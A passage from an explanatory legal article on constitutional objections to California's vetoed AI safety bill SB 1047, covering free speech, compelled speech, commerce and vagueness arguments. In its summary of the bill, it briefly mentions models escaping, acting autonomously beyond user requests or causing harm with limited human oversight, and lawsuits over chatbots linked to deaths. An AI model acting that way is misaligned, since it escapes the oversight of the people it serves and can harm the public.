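# Constitutional objections to California's SB 1047

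## What did SB 1047 require, and which constitutional rules were raised against it?

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

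Most state AI laws of that period dealt with harmful outputs, such as discrimination or deceptive images. SB 1047 would have regulated how companies develop models. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, stresses this difference. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of its suggestions, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it too. Much of the fight was over policy questions, such as whether the catastrophic risks were real, how the bill would affect open-source software, and whether the federal government should act instead. Opponents also raised constitutional objections based on free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness.

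### Who and what the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models," which were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) using computing that cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing.

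From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, pointed out this limit on the agency in response to complaints that the bill was onerous.

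The 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quoted Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations. By September, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *Regulating the Future* (2024) that publicly available models were just below the threshold and that the next generation would most likely cross it.

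The precautions were all aimed at "critical harms," which the bill defined as any of the following, where a covered model caused them or materially enabled them:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
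- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not hold developers responsible for harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm caused by other software to which their model had made no material contribution.

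### A developer's duties, in order

The general standard was reasonable care, the familiar test from negligence law. (The spring versions had worked differently, around a "positive safety determination," a developer's certified finding that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in its model.)

Before training began, a developer had to have cybersecurity adequate to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded hackers. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. Critics called this a kill switch, though it did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

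Before training, the developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, the bill's central document. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol, all in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol and could redact it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information. The state Attorney General could demand the unredacted version.

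More duties applied before a developer could release a model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not avoid them by keeping the model for its own staff. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests that would let a third party repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use. The developer decided this without advance approval from the state, but the Attorney General could challenge the decision in court.

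Within 30 days of first use or release, the developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to repeat this every year while the model stayed in commercial or public use. The statement had to assess the nature and scale of the critical harms the model might cause, and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them. From 2026 an independent auditor had to check compliance annually, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided the incident demonstrably raised the risk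 of a critical harm.

The bill also applied to one other kind of business, operators of computing clusters, which it defined as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records of these checks for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

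Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill; Gibson Dunn noted that it gave private parties no right to sue. A developer faced a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were therefore at least $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for any later one, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol,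 whether it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of other developers.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8–0 on June 18 and the judiciary committee 9–1 on July 2. The appropriations committee approved it 11–3 on August 15, on condition of amendments. Writing for one of the bill's sponsoring groups in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin described the amendments as a response to concerns from industry, academia and open-source developers. After further changes on August 22, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version 30–9 the next day.

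Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do. He gave no constitutional reason for the veto and did not mention free speech, the Commerce Clause or vagueness.

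Newsom's veto came closest to a constitutional subject when he addressed whether a state should act at all, and he sided with Wiener on that question. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, replying that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. That political judgment would not have bound a court, but it means the veto doesn't support the constitutional case against the bill. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

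### The First Amendment and its levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It limits laws that force people to speak (compelled speech) as well as laws that stop them, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bars on expression before it takes place. The protection is not absolute. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, describes the questions that courts ask in sequence, and the answers to the early ones often determine the outcome.

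A court asks whether the law regulates speech at all. Writing and pictures are speech, and so are the creation and dissemination of information. Lower courts have extended protection to computer code where it communicates ideas. A law that mainly governs non-expressive conduct, on the other hand, may raise no First Amendment issue even if it burdens speech incidentally. If speech is involved, the court asks whether the law is content based, meaning that it singles out speech for its topic or message, and whether the speech is commercial. The answers determine how hard the government must work to defend the law:

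| Test | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, including many that compel a particular message | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws; most limits on commercial speech | An important or substantial interest, and a burden on speech not much broader than it requires |
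| *Zauderer* review (after a 1985 Supreme Court case) | Required disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable relation to a sufficient state interest, without undue burden |
| Rational basis | Laws on conduct that is not expressive | A rational reason for the law |

Governments rarely win under strict scrutiny. They have a better chance under intermediate scrutiny and a good chance under *Zauderer*. Much of the dispute over a disclosure law is therefore about which test applies.

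The Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling interest, but under intermediate or strict scrutiny the government may still have to prove that the harm it fears is real and not conjectural. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticized SB 1047 on policy grounds for addressing hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks. The same criticism could have become a legal argument in a First Amendment case.

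### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court reads the same clause to bar states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum for an industry group, opens by describing both the power and the limit.

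The doctrine has three branches, as the lawyer Paul Mezzina explains in *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, an interview by a16z, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047. The least disputed branch bars states from discriminating against out-of-state commerce. New Jersey could not close its landfills to garbage from other states, and Hawaii could not give tax breaks only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. SB 1047 did not discriminate in this way, since its thresholds were the same for developers inside and outside California.

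Of the two remaining branches, one is *Pike* balancing, under which courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The other concerns state laws that control business conducted wholly in other states. It mattered for SB 1047 because, as Gibson Dunn observed, the bill's text did not require a covered developer to be located in California or to train or offer its model there. Both branches are weaker since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a challenge to a California law on pork sales. Even the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, which looks for new grounds for attacking state AI laws, accepts that the decision narrowed the doctrine.

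### Vagueness

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this rule more strictly where a vague law could deter people from lawful speech, and more leniently to business regulation with civil penalties, so the strength of a vagueness claim against SB 1047 depended partly on the speech question. Opponents raised this objection, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version also called the bill's language "arguably overly vague" and remarked on how often it used the word "reasonable".

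### Facial and as-applied challenges

A company can bring any of these claims as an as-applied or a facial challenge. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is unconstitutional as enforced against its own activity, and a win usually protects that company alone. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the law, or a whole provision of it, for everyone. Facial challenges are harder to win. Outside speech cases, the challenger must usually show that the law is invalid in every application. In speech cases, the somewhat easier overbreadth test requires the challenger to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its legitimate ones.

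The Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on July 1, 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Industry groups had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that the Court declined to settle them because nobody had worked out the laws' full range of applications, permissible and impermissible. A facial challenge to SB 1047 as a whole would have faced the same difficulty, since the bill combined duties that look like plain conduct, such as cybersecurity, with duties to write and publish. The bill also contained a severability clause, so a court could have struck down the compliance statements and left the shutdown requirement in place.

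Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody had grounds to challenge it in court, and any verdict on its constitutionality is a prediction from other cases. Gibson Dunn predicted that many provisions, including the technical precautions, would likely survive, but that the required assessments were more vulnerable to challenge. For the assessments, the firm relied on two decisions against other California laws by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The court issued the first on August 16, 2024, and the second on September 4, after the legislature had passed SB 1047.

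## Would limits on releasing AI models have restricted free speech?

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents made two separate arguments that this restricted free speech. The first was that model weights are a kind of computer code, which courts have recognized as speech, so a law against publishing weights is censorship. The second was that if a chatbot's answers are protected speech, California could not keep a company from offering the chatbot because of what it might tell people.

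Either theory could succeed without the other. The first would do little for a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access through a website. But a developer that publishes its weights could win on the first even if no court protected a chatbot's answers. In June 2024, shortly after the bill passed the Senate, three law professors set out both theories and rejected them in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024). The three disagreed with one another about whether the bill was good policy.

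### The prior restraint and kill switch claims

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made an especially broad version of the code argument. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of code. It claimed that the Supreme Court had consistently recognized programming language as protected speech, citing *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

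In *Reno* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on sending indecent material to minors over the internet. In *Brown* (2011) it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, reasoning that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, much as books and films do. Both decisions protect expression that reaches people through a computer, but neither considered whether the underlying source code is speech. The Court has never decided that question. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who also thought the bill probably unconstitutional, conceded in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) that only lower courts had treated software as speech.

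Calling SB 1047 a prior restraint is also questionable because the classic prior restraint is a licensing system, in which a publisher needs an official's approval before publishing. The bill required no such approval, and its civil penalties could only follow a violation.

The spring version of SB 1047 barred developers from beginning to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, as Rinehart recorded in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024). If training a model is expression, that rule would have resembled a prior restraint, because it would have stopped the expression before it existed. The final text's ban covered use and release instead, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to forbid a particular release in advance. If publishing a model's weights is speech, an injunction against publishing them would have been a prior restraint.

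In September 2024, after the bill had passed, Rinehart wrote in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* that mandating a kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment." He gave no argument for this there, but referred readers to his earlier work, which built on a commentary by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution.

Villasenor wrote *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* in April 2023, before SB 1047 existed, in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that the First Amendment protects the receipt of information, so a company that has lawfully gathered a dataset has a "good (though untested) argument" that it may train a model on it. Rinehart quoted that passage in a March 2024 piece about a pause and also cited two court decisions on encryption software.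 In May, he wrote that the same analysis could extend to most of SB 1047.

Nobody in this chain explained how a shutdown requirement restricts speech. Villasenor's argument concerns a right to learn from data, but a developer that must be able to shut a model down is still free to train it. His argument would have applied better to the spring version's rule against starting training. A better objection would be that if California forced a popular chatbot offline, its users would lose a source of information that they might have a First Amendment interest in keeping. But SB 1047 required developers only to be able to shut a model down and to write the conditions for doing so into their own protocols. The time to raise this objection would have been after a court ordered a shutdown.

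### What the code cases decided

The idea that code is speech comes mainly from three appeals court decisions between 1999 and 2001. Lawyers often cite them for the rule that the First Amendment presumptively protects all code. Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. She found their reasoning more limited and less consistent than such a broad rule would require.

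In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a professor wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm, and export rules required him to get a license first. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. The majority held that cryptographers' source code, the human-readable form of a program, was expressive because they used it to state ideas precisely and let their peers check them. It expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought the source code was a tool for building an encryption machine.

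Rinehart calls *Bernstein* the benchmark and writes that the Ninth Circuit struck down the export rules, but he leaves out that the court then granted a rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place because the case became moot. Krause still found the opinion "illuminating", and another judge may find its reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind any court, even in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

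*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules and another professor, who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit went further than the *Bernstein* panel and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

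The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), was about a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The defendant had posted the source code and the object code online, and federal copyright law prohibited trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom:

- When a programmer uses code to instruct a computer, the First Amendment never protects that communication.
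- When a programmer communicates with a program's user, it may, depending on whether the program conveys information that engages the user's mind or will.
- When a programmer communicates with another programmer, the First Amendment presumptively applies to source code and object code alike, because a person can understand them.

The defendant in *Corley* benefited from the last rule but still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the copyright law because Congress had targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, and anything the code taught other programmers was incidental to that target.

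The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* thus accepted that code is speech and considered its function afterward, when deciding how much protection it gets. In *Defense Distributed*, the Third Circuit considered function first. The company publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's license. The court, in an opinion by Judge Krause, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show that the use of the code at issue communicates ideas. It said courts should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it conveys.

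Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task just by being written. She added that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. The company also argued that its files were information and that the Supreme Court had said disseminating information is speech. Krause replied that this remark, in a 2011 case about prescription records, was not part of the holding.

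Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint. The ruling therefore left open whether New Jersey's ban would survive a better-drafted suit. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even said the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, if judges find it expressive enough. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the Third Circuit has split the appeals courts, and asks whether communicative code is covered "without more". The Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on November 25, 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport* docket, 2026). If the justices take the case, they could give the first national answer.

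### Are model weights anyone's expression?

Weights do not exactly fit any of these cases. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned text that a person had written for others to read. Salib and colleagues point out that a training process, not a human, sets the weights, and that people cannot simply read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. They conclude that weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone intends to convey a particularized message and whether viewers are likely to understand it.

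The description of training is right, but the legal test, which requires a specific message, may be too narrow. Courts use it for acts such as burning a flag, where it is unclear whether anything is being communicated. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that speech does not need a specific message, because that requirement would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings without First Amendment protection. People also have a right to publish things they did not compose. So a court might look beyond the fact that a machine set the numbers, especially since people chose the training data and goals.

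The argument that nobody can read weights is stronger, but it has weaknesses. Experts who spend months interpreting weights are still doing a kind of reading, and the *Corley* court extended presumptive First Amendment coverage to object code because some programmers can understand it. A developer could also argue that it publishes weights so other scientists can inspect the model, test the developer's claims and build on its methods. That resembles the peer review that persuaded the *Bernstein* majority. A court following *Defense Distributed* would want specific evidence of such uses.

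However, most people who download weights want to run the model, not study the numbers. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a product liability case about a mushroom guide. It contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which convey information but are technical tools that pilots rely on, like a compass. Krause used the case in reasoning about code, and a California judge could use it in the same way for weights.

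The argument that model weights are protected speech is therefore weak for an ordinary release and more plausible for one with a documented scientific purpose. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the litigation risks of licensing AI models, is compatible with this view. Its summary lists algorithms and outputs, but not weights, as things the First Amendment may protect to some degree, and adds that such protection would not rule out regulation.

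### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Salib and colleagues argue that a general-purpose chatbot's outputs are not a message from anyone. A story-driven video game carries what its makers wanted to convey, but a chatbot can produce nearly anything, including claims its makers have never considered or would reject. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about. It can also name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees.

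Developers do not endorse each answer a model gives, but they may still make expressive choices when they select training data, reward some kinds of answer over others, and write rules about tone and forbidden subjects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of a chatbot's creators and users, and warns that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Salib and colleagues agree that such a ban would be unconstitutional, but disagree with EFF mostly about how far the protection extends beyond political censorship.

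Less than four weeks after the professors' article appeared, the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. An AI developer could now argue that it does something similar when it decides what a model learns and what it refuses to discuss. In slides prepared for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) went further and cited *Moody* for the rule that AI outputs receive First Amendment protection.

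*Moody* did not decide that. The posts in that case came from human users, and the Court discussed companies that enforced their own content rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it has an AI tool remove "hateful" posts and relies on the tool to determine which posts are hateful. Even on a generous reading, *Moody* would have done little to support a challenge to SB 1047's safeguards. Developers that train their models to refuse help with weapons would struggle to claim that California is suppressing an answer they want to give, though a developer that left out such refusals on principle could make that claim more sincerely.

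Another argument, which does not depend on the developer's message, is that the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights, not the senders'. On this view, it makes no difference that a chatbot has no intentions or that AI systems have no constitutional rights. The legal scholar Alexander Tsesis defends the latter position in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*.

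Salib and colleagues accept that listeners have rights here. In a longer article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib groups outputs with things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, which the Constitution allows governments to regulate more than speech itself. The free speech group FIRE also calls AI a tool for communication and finding information in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but it says that whether outputs are protected has profound implications for free speech. Calling AI a tool does not settle that question. A printing press is also a tool, and courts would closely scrutinize a law that shut one down because of what it might print.

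#### *Garcia* and the rulings since the veto

FIRE filed its brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early test of these arguments in court. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company replied that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as courts have let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she also required the company to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media, but in her view it had not explained how they were alike.

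Both sides have overstated this ruling. Tech Justice Law Project, which supported the mother's case, describes it as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention. The judge found only that the company had not yet shown that they are protected. Eric Goldman wrote on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the defense may have read the words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again. He was also baffled that the judge doubted whether words strung together by a model are speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the decision.

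The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, so no higher court will resolve the dispute. The ruling remains a trial judge's preliminary view in a suit over one person's death, and it would not have bound a court hearing a challenge to SB 1047.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) also calls the First Amendment status of generative AI outputs unsettled. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) responds to the recent lawsuits by pointing to flag burning, lies about military honors and other disturbing speech that the Supreme Court has protected. It argues that a hard case is no reason to doubt that words are speech. The comparison works well for chatbots that offend or mislead, but it is less helpful for SB 1047, which targeted practical assistance with mass killing and large-scale sabotage.

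Newer lawsuits may produce firmer answers. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing an AI model is itself expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. This version of the editorial choice argument could also apply to a safety law. HR Dive reported that the court then paused enforcement at the request of both sides, so it did not have to rule on the argument at that stage. The Justice Department joined the suit, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says its complaint rests on equal protection.

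Another pending case involves harm closer to the kind SB 1047 addressed. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment. A ruling could show how courts treat chatbot answers that allegedly helped someone kill. But it would concern liability after a death, whereas SB 1047 could have prevented a model's release.

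### Would the release ban have survived scrutiny?

If a court found some speech in model weights or outputs, Salib and colleagues say, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the courts did in *Junger* and *Corley*. They think the bill passes easily because its aim is unrelated to suppressing expression, the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller interests than the bill's, including preventing petty crime, and the state need not choose the least restrictive method.

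They illustrate the point with a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. Likewise, a rule that kept a dangerous model off the market would be valid even if the developer had no way to make it safe. They would object only to extreme rules, such as rejecting every developer's safety certification without reading it.

The comparison is incomplete because a fire official does not care what the effigy represents, while a model could fail a weapons test because of the words it writes. If a court saw the ban as aimed at the content of those words, it would probably apply strict scrutiny. The paper's fallback argument illustrates this risk. The paper notes that the Supreme Court has allowed limits on very dangerous speech, including speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. In the leading case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law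 Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. But it used a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the groups. It also stressed that the law left independent speech alone, and a developer that posts weights for everybody is not working with any terrorist group.

Under either test, California would also have needed evidence of the danger, which Rinehart called highly contested in 2024. A law against harm that is already happening is much easier to defend, as a 2026 case shows. A court again refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which xAI had challenged. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing sexualized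 images that were already spreading. The judge also weighed xAI's delay in suing against the company, so the refusal did not depend on that interest alone.

California had less direct evidence of mass-casualty harm, but the tests that SB 1047 required would have generated some, so a dispute over one release would have depended on findings about that model. The bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere also helped the state argue that the restrictions fit their purpose. The size threshold weakened that argument, because under strict scrutiny a challenger could have used Newsom's complaint about smaller models to argue that the law did not really serve its purpose.

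### An example: weights that might help build a biological weapon

A hypothetical company has spent $150 million on computing to train a model above the bill's threshold, and wants to post the weights for anyone to download. In testing, biologists find that the model gives useful help, which they could not find in public sources, with some steps of making a pathogen more dangerous. They cannot tell whether this help would be enough for an amateur to succeed. The company can train the model to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

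Under the spring version, this company could not have certified that it had reasonably excluded the hazard, so it would have needed safeguards. Salib and colleagues acknowledged that openly released weights probably could not meet those requirements. Under the final text, uncertainty alone would not have stopped the release. The company would have had to assess whether an unreasonable risk remained after it had taken reasonable care. If one did, it could not have published the weights, but it might still have sold access through its own servers, where it could monitor users and block requests.

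If the company sued for the right to publish the model's weights, it would do best to present the release as science, with a paper explaining the training method and statements from researchers who plan to study the weights. California would reply that nearly everyone who downloads them will run the model rather than study it. The company could then lose under the approach in *Defense Distributed*, but under *Corley* it would have a fair chance of persuading a court that the First Amendment applies at least in part.

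The next dispute would be over function, where the biological example is harder for the state than *Corley* was. The DVD program worked without its user having to understand it, while written advice about a pathogen has no effect until a person reads it, thinks about it and acts on it. The *Corley* court treated information that engages a user's mind as potentially protected, so the company could argue that California was restricting instructions because of what they teach. The state would answer that it was regulating the release of a machine that produces such help on demand for anyone, and had left the company free to publish its paper and argue for open models.

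If the court accepted the state's description and used intermediate scrutiny, California would probably win as long as the test results held up. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, and the company could still share its research in other ways, such as giving vetted scientists access. The outcome would be less certain under strict scrutiny. The company could argue that the state should control laboratory materials instead of software, and California would have to prove that such controls were not enough.

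Different facts could change the result. If the biologists had found nothing beyond what libraries already hold, the bill itself would probably have allowed the release. If the danger were that the model could break into a power grid's computers on its own, the harm could occur without anyone reading its output, so the company would have a much weaker claim that California was restricting speech.

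## Would required safety statements have been compelled speech?

A developer could have challenged SB 1047's documentation requirements without first persuading a court that model weights or chatbot answers are speech. A safety report written in English is plainly speech, and California would have been forcing the company to write it. The dispute would have been over how strong a justification the state needed, which would have depended on what each document had to contain.

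### What developers had to write, and for whom

The final text required five documents from a developer:

| Document | Main contents | Who would have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Planned tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General could demand the full version |
| Risk assessment before use or release | Whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, with test records that others could repeat | Nobody automatically; the developer kept the records |
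| Statement of compliance | The harms the model might cause, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them | The Attorney General |
| Audit report | An independent auditor's findings on compliance | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General could demand the full version |
| Safety incident report | Events such as the theft of model weights | The Attorney General, within 72 hours |

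Gibson Dunn lists one other required statement, a notice telling employees and contractors about their whistleblower rights. Many employment laws require similar notices, so a compelled-speech challenge to this one would have been unlikely.

In the June version, the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, would have received most of these documents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), developers would have sent the Division their protocols, any changes within 10 business days, annual certifications and incident reports. It would then have published anonymized safety reports.

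### Who raised the objection in 2024?

In a client alert prepared while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, Gibson Dunn argued that the assessments might unconstitutionally compel developers to create speech. It relied on two Ninth Circuit rulings, *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

In August 2024, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted more generally, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, that *NetChoice* would help defeat AI regulations. He called mandatory risk assessments a "currently trendy pro-censorship regulatory tool". Goldman had filed a brief in the case.

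The free speech claims that Chamber of Progress and Will Rinehart published against SB 1047 concerned code and the kill switch instead. That is a little surprising for Chamber of Progress, which had joined a brief in *NetChoice*. The clearest version of the objection seems to have come from lawyers reading new decisions, not from the campaign against the bill. It also came too late to shape the text. The legislature made its last changes on August 22, six days after *NetChoice* and 13 days before *X Corp.*

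### When can a state make a company speak?

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding purely factual and uncontroversial information about his own services. The requirement only had to be reasonably related to the state's goal of preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

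The Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which also concerned a California law. The state had required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost public services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

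California also required unlicensed centers to say that they had no license. This was a fact about the centers themselves, but the Court ruled against the state because it had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice and had demanded it in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

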